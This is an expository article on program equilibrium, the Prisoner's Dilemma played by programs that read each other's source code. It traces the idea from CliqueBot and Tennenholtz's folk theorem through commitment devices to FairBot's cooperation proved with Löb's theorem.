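# Conditional cooperation between programs that read each other's code: from CliqueBot to renegotiation

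## Games played by programs that can read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the source code of the other players' programs and outputs an action. These actions determine the players' payoffs. Game theorists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s because it lets self-interested players cooperate in a one-shot game where, under the standard analysis, they never would.

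Howard (1988) took the idea for *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* from K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's whole text) written on their foreheads. As the paper was going to print, Howard learned that Preston McAfee had reached the same main result in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" and the general theory in *Program Equilibrium*.

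### The base game

The base game is the ordinary game whose actions the programs choose, and in most of this literature it is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the name and the story about prison sentences to Albert Tucker. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, neither knowing what the other has chosen. With the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use, the game looks like this (Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell):

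| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one point in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same holds for Player 2. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

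A player may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing among the actions with fixed probabilities, and in this game a single number describes it, the probability of cooperating. Write *p* for a player's own probability and *q* for the other player's. The player's expected payoff is then

1 + 3*q* − *p*.

The expression matches the table when *p* and *q* are 0 or 1: mutual cooperation gives 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, lone cooperation 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, lone defection 1 + 3 − 0 = 4, and mutual defection 1. Because it is right in all four cells and contains no product of *p* and *q*, it also gives the correct average payoff when the players choose randomly, even if their choices are correlated. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one point and raises the other player's by three.

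A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the formula, a player's own choice appears only as −*p*, so the best *p* is 0 for any *q*. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the base game.

### One round of a program game

Suppose now that the players submit programs. A round has four steps.

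1. **Submission.** Each player writes a program in an agreed language and hands it in without having seen the other's. From then on neither player can change anything.
2. **Reading.** Each program receives the text of the other program as its input.
3. **Execution.** A computer runs both programs. Each run ends in an action of the base game, or in a probability of cooperating from which the computer draws an action.
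4. **Payoff.** The players receive what the table gives for that pair of actions.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls the setup a meta-game, since it is an ordinary game whose actions are programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) writes player *i*'s payoff as *u*ᵢ(prog₁(prog₂), prog₂(prog₁)), where prog₁(prog₂) is the output of Player 1's program when given Player 2's program as input.

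A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a set of submitted programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs. Suppose Player 2 submits a program whose entire text is "cooperate", and Player 1 submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is exactly "cooperate" and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. Player 2 cannot gain by switching, because Player 1's program would defect against any other text and leave Player 2 with at most 1. But Player 1 can gain by submitting "defect", which earns 4 against a program that always cooperates, so the pair is not a program equilibrium.

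Two programs that always defect form an equilibrium. In Duclaux and colleagues' framework, any equilibrium of the base game in which players choose definite actions remains an equilibrium of the program game when each action is replaced by a program that always plays it. Reading code therefore adds equilibria without removing mutual defection. For mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium too, both programs have to be conditional, and each has to recognise the other as a program worth cooperating with. The simplest program that achieves this is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

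### Halting and self-reference

The definition needs two technical conditions before it works.

The first concerns programs that never finish. An obvious way to write a good program is to have it run the opponent's program and respond to the result. Howard considered this and saw that if the opponent's program does the same, each run starts another run inside it, and neither program ever returns an action. The table has no row for this case. Authors have handled it in several ways, and the choice affects which programs a player can write.

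Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every program stops. The language can compare two texts but has no instruction for running one, so no program can simulate another. To discourage faulty programs, he gives anyone who submits one a payoff worse than any in the base game. Howard lets programs compute what they like within a fixed time or number of steps. Oesterheld allows the rules to assign a default action, such as defection, to a program that does not halt. If the default is defection, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains nothing by stalling that it could not gain by defecting openly. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoff undefined when programs run forever, and ask only whether a player could gain by switching to a program that halts against the others with probability 1.

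The other condition is that a program must be able to refer to its own code. Suppose both players submit the program from the example above, which cooperates only with the text "cooperate". Each program reads a text longer than that one word, so both defect. Adding the program's own text to the texts it accepts is impossible, because a text that contained a complete copy of itself and anything more would have to be longer than itself.

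The easy solution is to give each program access to its own code. Oesterheld supplies it as an extra input, while Tennenholtz's language has a keyword, MY PROGRAM, that stands for the text of the program that contains it. Neither is strictly necessary, because a program can reconstruct its own text using the technique behind quines, which are programs that print their own source code. Oesterheld notes that the same results hold if programs receive only the opponent's code.

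Howard gives an example in plain English of an algorithm whose first half is a set of instructions and whose second half is the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions tell the reader to check that the first part of a proposed algorithm matches the quoted text and that the rest is that same text inside quotation marks. The quoted passage copies only half the algorithm, so the length problem does not arise, but it is enough to rebuild the other half. An appendix implements this in the programming language BASIC, with eighteen lines of instructions, followed by eighteen lines that store those instructions as data and a line marking the end. The program goes through the stored lines twice, comparing the opponent's text first with the lines as they stand and then with the word DATA added in front of each.

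Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, guarantees that self-referring programs exist in any general-purpose language, not just BASIC. The theorem also covers groups of programs that refer to one another, and *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses it this way.

### Why a readable program is a conditional commitment

Defection dominates in the base game because it gives a player a higher payoff than cooperation for any fixed action by the other player. In the program game, the other player's action cannot be assumed fixed, because it is the output of a program that has read the player's own. Submitting a less cooperative program may change that action too.

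Under the payoff formula, a player who lowers their own probability of cooperating by *x* gains *x* points but loses three times the amount by which the other player's probability falls. The change does not benefit them if the other's probability falls by at least *x*/3. A cooperative program equilibrium is therefore a pair of programs in which each reacts at least this strongly to any departure by the other player.

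Submitting a program is a commitment because the player cannot reconsider afterward. The commitment is useful because it can depend on the opponent's program. If a player commits to cooperate whatever the opponent submits, the opponent can defect and get 4, leaving the player with 0.

A promise to cooperate lacks the first of these features. When the player who made the promise has to act, defecting still earns one point more, as in the original table, and the other player knows it. A program removes this later choice, since the computer executes the same text that the opponent's program has read. Conditional promises have a further problem. If two people each promise to cooperate provided the other does, it is unclear whether either has committed to anything, because each promise depends on the other. Tennenholtz presents program equilibrium as a way to give such promises an exact meaning,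 because the text of the program fixes what it checks and what it does with the result.

Economists knew other conditional commitments before this one. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, which describes program equilibrium as a sophisticated form of conditional delegation, mentions two. Shops that bind themselves to match any competitor's price can make the monopoly price the dominant choice for all of them, and a legal contract commits each party on condition that the other is committed as well. (The first example is a reminder that cooperation between players may come at the expense of everyone else.)

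Repeated play is the standard explanation of how selfish players come to cooperate, but it works differently from a program game. A strategy called grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after. Suppose each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Cooperating forever is then worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting at once is worth 4 in the first round and γ/(1 − γ) from the rest, so grim trigger deters defection if γ is at least 1/3. The defector still gets the 4, so only the loss of future cooperation can deter it. This threat fails when the players have too little future together. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war, which is fought only once, and Howard points out that players will defect throughout even a long series if they know in advance how many rounds there will be. In a program game, each program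 reacts to its opponent's code within a single round, and the two actions take effect at the same time.

### What the model stands for

Tennenholtz had software agents in mind, such as the simple proxies that bid on a user's behalf in eBay auctions. Cooper and colleagues have since suggested that program games could also model people who design AI agents to act for them, the agents themselves, smart contracts (agreements written as code that executes automatically), institutions whose rules are open to inspection, and language models, with their instructions as the programs. Duclaux and colleagues add company bylaws and constitutions. They call full mutual transparency a strong assumption, however, because outsiders can often query a deployed AI model but can't inspect its weights.

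Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning up the streets of its own town at 3, and neither cares about the other's town. Each fund gets 40,000 units if both give to the climate and 30,000 if both give locally. If only one gives locally, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition cannot help because neither fund will have more money to give. But if AI systems manage the funds, and donors insist that the code be public, each system can make its gift depend on the other's code.

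Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper sets out a research agenda for cooperative AI, the study of how to build AI systems that can reach mutually beneficial outcomes with one another and with people. Introductory slides on the field from the University of Waterloo (2025) define commitment as the ability to make credible promises when cooperation needs them, which is close to what a readable program provides. Conitzer and Oesterheld worry about cooperation because good individual agents may not be enough. They describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7, where the service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, split equally if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level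 above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each, even though both care mostly about the quality of the service.

The agenda presents program games as one possible way out of such traps, alongside repetition, gradual disarmament and cooperation between copies of the same system. They appeal to Conitzer and Oesterheld partly for a methodological reason. An agent that tries to predict an opponent who is also predicting it has no clear place to begin, but asking which programs the designers should submit turns the problem into an ordinary one about Nash equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that this analysis assumes rational designers and does not explain how an agent should learn or reason its way to a cooperative program by itself. In the experiments they cite, standard learning algorithms in program games settle on mutual defection.

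## CliqueBot: cooperating only with an exact copy

CliqueBot compares the opponent's source code with its own. If the two texts match character for character, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects:

```
CliqueBot(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text == my_text:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

The program gets its own text by one of the techniques described above, such as a quine. It does not run the opponent's program or try to predict it, so it always halts.

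### Why two copies form an equilibrium

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each program finds a match, both cooperate, and each player gets 3.

If Player 1 keeps CliqueBot and Player 2 submits any other program, CliqueBot defects because the texts differ, regardless of what the other program does. Player 2 then gets 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability that the new program cooperates, so Player 2 gets at most 1. Choosing at random among several programs does not help either, because every text other than CliqueBot earns at most 1. The game is symmetric, so Player 1 has no profitable change either.

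A player who departs from the shared text loses at least two points, so CliqueBot can be worth submitting even when the player is unsure about the opponent. Suppose a player believes that the opponent will submit the identical text with probability *r* and will otherwise defect. CliqueBot then earns 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r* on average, while a program that always defects earns 1, so CliqueBot is better for any *r* above 0. It also never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls such programs unexploitable.

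CliqueBot is not the best choice against every opponent, though. Against a program that cooperates only with the one-word text "cooperate", CliqueBot earns 1, while that text would earn 3.

Howard illustrates the advantage of self-recognition with an imaginary tournament of ten programs, five that always defect and five copies of the self-recognising program. Each program plays every other once. His payoffs differ slightly from the ones used here, with 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each copy meets four other copies and five defectors, so it scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13 points, while each defector scores 9. If higher scores meant more offspring, a small group of defectors invading a population of copies would die out within a few generations.

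### Who described it

Four authors described this program or its setting between 1984 and 2004. The first was McAfee, in "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions" (1984), followed by Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the same topic in section 10.4 of *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), a book about economic agents with limited reasoning ability. Tennenholtz's 2004 paper made the idea widely known among computer scientists.

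Howard calls the program MIRROR, and it is also known as "Cooperate with Copies" and IsMeBot. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), Oesterheld credits the exact-copy program to Tennenholtz and proposes εGroundedFairBot, which uses simulation instead of comparing texts.

Howard came to the program through a philosophical dispute over an argument that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport made in the 1960s for cooperating even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. He reasoned that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so each should compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperate. The argument is controversial because one player's decision does not cause the other's. Howard wanted to avoid questions about free will and backwards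 causation, so he assumed that the players know each other's algorithms, rather than that they know each other to be rational. In his model the case for cooperation no longer needs the disputed step, because a player who submits a different program changes how the opponent's program acts.

Howard gives two replies to the objection that two identical programs are really one individual, so that no game takes place between them. First, the programs could share only the subroutine they use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, like relatives with one gene in common. Second, a programmer could write two different programs, P and Q, each of which recognises the other but not itself. P and Q would then cooperate with each other but not with their own copies, which Howard compares to symbiosis.

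He also distinguishes this from cooperation among relatives in nature. Relatives share genes, and for a shared gene the two payoffs add up, so the dilemma disappears. A closer parallel is the green-beard effect, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and also makes them help others with the label. Mutants can cheat by displaying the label without helping anyone. CliqueBot is safe from such mutants because the label it looks for is the entire program, including the part that cooperates.

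Tennenholtz came to CliqueBot through computer science, starting from John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. CliqueBot runs its own instructions but only reads the opponent's program, without running it. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each wants the other's space open and their own closed, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

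### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz then extends the construction from the Prisoner's Dilemma to every finite game. His theorem needs two definitions.

A payoff profile lists one payoff for each player. It is feasible if the players can obtain it on average when each independently plays a mixed strategy. Player *i*'s minimax payoff, *v*ᵢ, is the lowest payoff the others can hold player *i* to when player *i* responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best response is to defect too, so each player's minimax payoff is 1.

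According to the theorem, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible profiles that give every player *i* at least *v*ᵢ. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games that was widely known in the field before anyone published it.

To reach a given profile, all players submit the same text. It begins with two kinds of data:

- a target strategy for each player, which together produce the desired payoffs;
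- for each player *i*, a punishment, which consists of strategies for all the other players that together hold player *i* to *v*ᵢ.

The instructions come after the data. The program compares its own text with each other player's text in turn. If player *i*'s text is different, the program plays its part in punishing player *i* and stops. If all the texts match, it plays its own target strategy.

Tennenholtz's language has a keyword, MY INDEX, that identifies which player a program is acting for, so identical texts can behave differently. For example, Player 1's copy can cooperate half the time while Player 2's copy always cooperates. CliqueBot is the special case in which both targets are cooperation and both punishments are defection.

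Suppose player *i* alone submits something else. All the other programs detect the same mismatch and play their parts in the same punishment, so player *i* gets at most *v*ᵢ. The target payoff was at least that much, so player *i* has gained nothing. The deviating program can read the planned punishment in the other programs' texts, but the definition of *v*ᵢ already allows for the best possible response. (If two players deviate at once, the remaining programs punish whichever of them comes first in the order of comparison. This does not affect the proof, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time.)

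Tennenholtz states the converse, that program equilibria yield no other payoffs, without spelling out a proof. In the two-player case, the programs output mixed strategies and the computer draws the two actions independently, so the payoffs are feasible by definition. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player also has a mixed strategy that earns at least the minimax payoff on average against anything the opponent does. If a player got less than that, the player could gain by submitting a program that plays this strategy without reading anything, however the opponent's program reacted to the change. The original programs were therefore not an equilibrium. With three or more players, the minimax theorem does not always guarantee such a strategy, and the proof needs a different argument.

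### Enforcing a probability

The construction can enforce mixed strategies, which are hard to enforce by observing actions alone. Suppose the players agree that Player 1 will cooperate with probability 1/2. If Player 2 sees Player 1 defect, this could be the result of a fair draw, or Player 1 could have decided to defect all along. In a repeated game, Player 2 could compare a long record of actions with the agreed frequency, but in a one-shot game there is only one action to observe.

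A program's text states the probability of each action. In Tennenholtz's notation the instruction is DO(0.5, 0.5), where the first number is the probability of cooperating and the second that of defecting. A program with DO(0.4, 0.6) instead has a different text, so the opponent's program punishes it before either action is drawn. Player 1 therefore cannot change the probability even slightly without triggering the full punishment. This relies on the draw following the stated probabilities, which the model assumes. Real computers store numbers to limited precision, but *k* binary digits can represent a probability to within 2⁻ᵏ, and Tennenholtz notes that his results can accommodate this rounding.

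### Too many equilibria

Take the agreement in which Player 1 cooperates half the time and Player 2 always does. With *p* = 1/2 and *q* = 1, the payoff formula gives Player 1

1 + 3 × 1 − 1/2 = 3.5

and Player 2

1 + 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 1.5.

Both payoffs are above the minimax payoff of 1, so this is a program equilibrium by the theorem. Player 2 cooperates every time and receives less than half of what Player 1 receives, but would get at most 1 by submitting any other text. Player 1 cannot gain by cooperating less often, because that would also require a different text and leave Player 1 with at most 1.

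The formula makes it possible to list every equilibrium outcome of this game. Player 1's payoff, 1 + 3*q* − *p*, is at least 1 when *p* is at most 3*q*, and Player 2's payoff is at least 1 when *q* is at most 3*p*. An agreement is therefore stable whenever neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other. If one draws all the combinations of *p* and *q* as a square, the stable ones fill two thirds of its area. Here are five of them:

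| Player 1 cooperates with probability | Player 2 cooperates with probability | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3.67 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Critics of folk theorems object that they allow too many outcomes to predict much. The theorem shows that rational players can cooperate with each other, but it equally allows them to submit a text that makes both cooperate only one time in ten. Both would prefer to cooperate always, but a player who switches to the better text alone gets 1 instead of 1.2.

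The multiplicity also creates a bargaining problem. Player 1 wants both players to submit the text that gives Player 1 a payoff of 3.5 and Player 2 a payoff of 1.5, and Player 2 wants the reverse. If each submits their preferred text, the texts don't match and both players get 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an equal split is an obvious compromise, but many games lack the symmetry that makes it obvious. Later work on renegotiation programs aims to help players recover from such failures.

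### One extra space

Players who want the same outcome can still fail to cooperate. Howard noticed that anyone can copy his BASIC program, insert a few spaces in one line and change the stored copy of that line to match. The new program recognises itself as reliably as the old one did, but the two versions defect against each other. Each player gets 1 instead of 3, even though the added spaces don't change how either program plays against its own copy. The result is a population of many types, each cooperating only with its own copies, which Howard remarks is "scarcely unknown in the real world".

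Later authors treat this fragility as the main defect of the exact-copy approach. Barasz and colleagues observe that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if their programmers merely use different schemes for encoding programs as numbers, and they compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Oesterheld calls the equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice. Cooper and colleagues extend the criticism to all the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, calling them very brittle.

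The criticism concerns how two players who write their programs separately would arrive at the same text, and it doesn't challenge the equilibrium proof. If the players can talk beforehand, one can send the other a file. They need no court to enforce the arrangement, because submitting the file is each player's best choice if they expect the other to submit it. But this works only for players who know in advance whom they will meet. A company that releases a software agent to deal with strangers cannot exchange files with every future counterpart.

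A published standard would help in that case. An organisation could issue a template with a blank for each target strategy, and anyone who wanted to cooperate would fill in the blanks and change nothing else. This would remove accidental differences in spacing, comments and variable names. The players would still have to fill in the blanks in the same way, so the bargaining problem would remain. Each new version of the standard would also prevent its users from cooperating with those who kept the old one.

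Another approach, and the second use of Howard's shared subroutine, is to check only the part of the opponent's code that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma. The check must also establish that the opponent uses that part, because a program could contain the right subroutine, never call it, and defect. This is simple when all programs follow a format in which the main routine always calls the same subroutine, but no general method can decide whether a given piece of code in an arbitrary program will ever run.

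CliqueBot could also carry a list of acceptable texts, which Barasz and colleagues consider a partial fix. Before the game begins, the author must make sure that every program on the list would cooperate with the extended CliqueBot. The program will still defect against a trustworthy opponent its author did not foresee. In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Nakayama generalises Howard's program more systematically. He proves that there is a kinship-recognising program that accepts a whole class of similar programs as well as its own copies. Proof-based programs go further and don't compare texts at all.

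### Commitment devices

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) models commitment without referring to source code. Each player chooses a commitment device, which could be a program, an agent, a newspaper advertisement or a contract. The rules of the game specify what each device does against every device the opponent might choose. A device responds to the opponent's device, never to that device's action.

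They illustrate the need for this restriction with two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each would have to be $50 below the other. Conditioning on actions causes similar trouble in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, nothing is. When devices respond only to devices, every pair leads to exactly one outcome. (Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, nevertheless study strategies that condition on actions, and prove that a suitable kind of equilibrium exists for them.)

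In the device version of CliqueBot, the device is a lawyer. Two divorcing spouses face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can be cooperative or aggressive. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Lawyers know one another's types. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3, but a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets 1. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice and is sometimes better.

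Either spouse can also go without a lawyer and choose an action directly, in which case the other spouse's lawyer cannot react to it. Kalai and colleagues call a set of devices voluntary if every player has this option. Their theorem holds for voluntary devices, so nobody has to make a commitment in order to take part.

Two flexible lawyers can differ in every other respect, so an extra space is harmless here. This works because the model assumes that everyone can recognise a lawyer's type. With computer programs, the difficulty is deciding which texts count as the same type, which CliqueBot does by checking whether they are identical. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they treat devices as mathematical constructs, and they leave open who would build them.

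### Lotteries that neither player can rig

Their folk theorem also covers more payoffs than Tennenholtz's. The difference shows up in a game that they call fight-or-relinquish:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is the dominant action, and two fighters get 2 each. The players would do much better to toss a coin and let the winner fight while the loser relinquishes, for an average of 5 each. Independent mixed strategies cannot produce this result, because sometimes both will fight and sometimes both will relinquish. If each fights with probability *x*, each gets 2*x*² + 10*x*(1 − *x*) on average. This is highest at *x* = 5/8, where it equals 3.125. Kalai and colleagues give the same figure as the best equal payoff that Tennenholtz's theorem allows in a variant of this game.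 (In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as the payoff formula implies, independent choices already reach every average that a coin toss could.)

The players need a shared coin flip, and they can produce one without an outside party. Each device contains a number, 0 or 1, which its owner picks at random. If the numbers are equal, Player 1 fights and Player 2 relinquishes. If they differ, the players swap roles. As long as one player picks 0 and 1 with equal probability, the two outcomes are equally likely, whatever the other player does. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery.

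The general construction works in the same way. Each device names a probability distribution over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices name the same distribution, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum selects an outcome from it. If the distributions differ, each device plays its fallback action, which its owner drew beforehand from the strategy that holds the opponent to the minimax payoff. The available devices cannot base their response on the other side's number or fallback action, so neither player can cheat by reading them.

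*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) brings the lottery back to computer programs. The programs may be arbitrary algorithms, and each contains a random string of digits. A program checks that the opponent's text matches the agreed text apart from that string, then combines the two strings to select the outcome. Players lose a small fraction of their payoff for each step of computation, and a program that never halts earns nothing, so players gain nothing by stalling. If the text does not match, the program runs the opponent's program to learn its action, then plays the action that hurts the opponent most. A deviator whose action is known in advance may be easier to punish than one who faces a mixed strategy, so in some games Fortnow's theorem allows even lower payoffs than the earlier theorems.

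None of this reduces the number of equilibria. Kalai and colleagues concede that their players need a high degree of coordination, since both must name the same distribution out of infinitely many. They compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. The two would hardly ever pick the same contract without talking, but they probably would after a non-binding conversation, as people do in real transactions. Kalai and colleagues also suggest looking for sets of devices that allow only efficient or fair outcomes. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), a preliminary draft with a similar aim, claims that a commitment protocol can always secure an efficient outcome. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the approach to players with private information. There the reachable payoffs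 must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player gains by acting as if their information were different.

### Contracts as formulas

In *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes still let players read each other's texts but replace programs with formulas of arithmetic. In Fortnow's account of an earlier manuscript, each player submits a formula that takes the Gödel numbers of both formulas as input and determines the player's action. Peters and Szentes obtain folk theorems like those of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues, including for more than two players.

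A formula does not have to run, so halting is not an issue. Formulas can also define responses that no program could compute. For example, a formula could depend on whether a given program ever halts, which is a definite fact of arithmetic even though no algorithm can determine it in every case. A computer therefore cannot, in general, work out what such a contract prescribes.

Formulas can refer to themselves much as programs can. By the diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic, there is a formula that prescribes cooperation exactly when the opponent's Gödel number equals its own. This formula is CliqueBot written in arithmetic, and it is just as fragile. It does not cooperate with a formula that has the same meaning but different wording, because the two have different Gödel numbers. But a formula can also express other properties of the opponent's text, such as whether a proof exists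 that the opponent will cooperate.

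## FairBot and PrudentBot: cooperating on proof

Instead of comparing texts, a program can run its opponent's code and copy the resulting action. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects, but, as Howard saw, two programs that simulate each other never finish.

Proofs offer a way out, because it is often possible to establish what a program will do without running it. Suppose a program counts to a trillion and then cooperates, whatever its input. Running it takes a trillion steps, but a few lines of reasoning about its text are enough to show that it cooperates. FairBot searches for reasoning of this kind:

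```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "opponent(FairBot) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, described FairBot there in 2010 and proved in an unpublished draft that it cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues published the proof with his permission and built a general theory around it at a 2013 Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in Berkeley. A later post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, points out that Slepnev's definition looks different from the one in their paper but is equivalent to it, and so is James Payor's condition for cooperation.

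### Arithmetic that can refer to proofs

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Gödel numbering encodes a program's text as a number and each step of its run as a calculation on numbers, so "program X cooperates when given the text of program Y" can be written as a very long statement of arithmetic.

A proof is also a text, in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so proofs have Gödel numbers too. This makes "PA contains a proof of P" another statement of arithmetic, which logicians write as □P. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes "PA proves P", which people assert about PA from outside, from □P, a sentence of arithmetic that can be a step in PA's own proofs.

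Oesterheld notes that FairBot as written above is not strictly a program, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the players as formulas of arithmetic, where X cooperates with Y if the formula X is true of Y's Gödel number. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, which a computer can run, also cooperates with itself if the limit is large enough.

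### Löb's theorem

If two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. It seems that they could both cooperate or both defect without violating their definitions. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles which of the two happens:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The arrow stands for "implies", so □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. According to the theorem, PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P. This may be surprising, since anyone who relies on PA trusts that whatever it proves is true.

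If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P is equivalent to the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, or in other words, that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this claim only if it also proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it is, which, as Levine points out, is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The general case of Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's theorem, which also holds for larger systems that contain PA. Suppose PA proved □P → P but did not prove P. Then adding "P is false" to the axioms would cause no contradiction, so the enlarged system would be consistent. The enlarged system would also prove that PA has no proof of P, because such a proof would make P true. It could also prove that if PA has no proof of P, then the enlarged system is consistent. It would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So PA must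 prove P.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose two people have written their own versions, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. By definition, each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other cooperates with it.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
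3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Any proof that both cooperate can be turned into a proof about either one.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Since PA proves line 5, each FairBot has the proof it needs. Both cooperate, and each player gets 3.

No similar argument shows that they defect. FairBot defects when a certain statement has no proof in PA, so a proof of mutual defection would have to show that PA cannot prove some statement. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so this would also show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

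Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge took another approach in *Program equilibrium: a program reasoning approach* (2013). Their strategies depend on what the opponents' strategies output, and they look for fixed points, which are combinations of actions consistent with every strategy. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the method does not always tell a program what to do. Kalai and colleagues showed that commitments to match the other player's action have the same problem. FairBot's action depends instead on whether the opponent's action can be proved, and a theorem of provability logic guarantees exactly one outcome for players defined by such conditions. Two of the Barasz group wrote software that computes these outcomes without searching for proofs.

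### Safe from exploitation

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. As long as PA proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate, and FairBot never gets the payoff of 0. For opponents that halt, PA's consistency is enough. If such an opponent defected, its whole run could be written out as a proof in PA that it defected, and a proof that it cooperated would contradict this. In an inconsistent system, FairBot would find a proof that any opponent cooperates, so it would cooperate even with a program that always defects.

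Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. A player who submits a different program against FairBot gets 3 if the new program provably cooperates. Otherwise FairBot defects, and the player gets at most 1.

### What "robust" means

Barasz and colleagues call this cooperation robust because it does not depend on how programmers write the programs. An extra space, a different programming language, or a different Gödel numbering makes no difference to FairBot. The two programs can even use different axioms, provided both systems contain a common core in which the argument works. For example, one FairBot could search for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They would still cooperate, even though the two extra axioms contradict each other.

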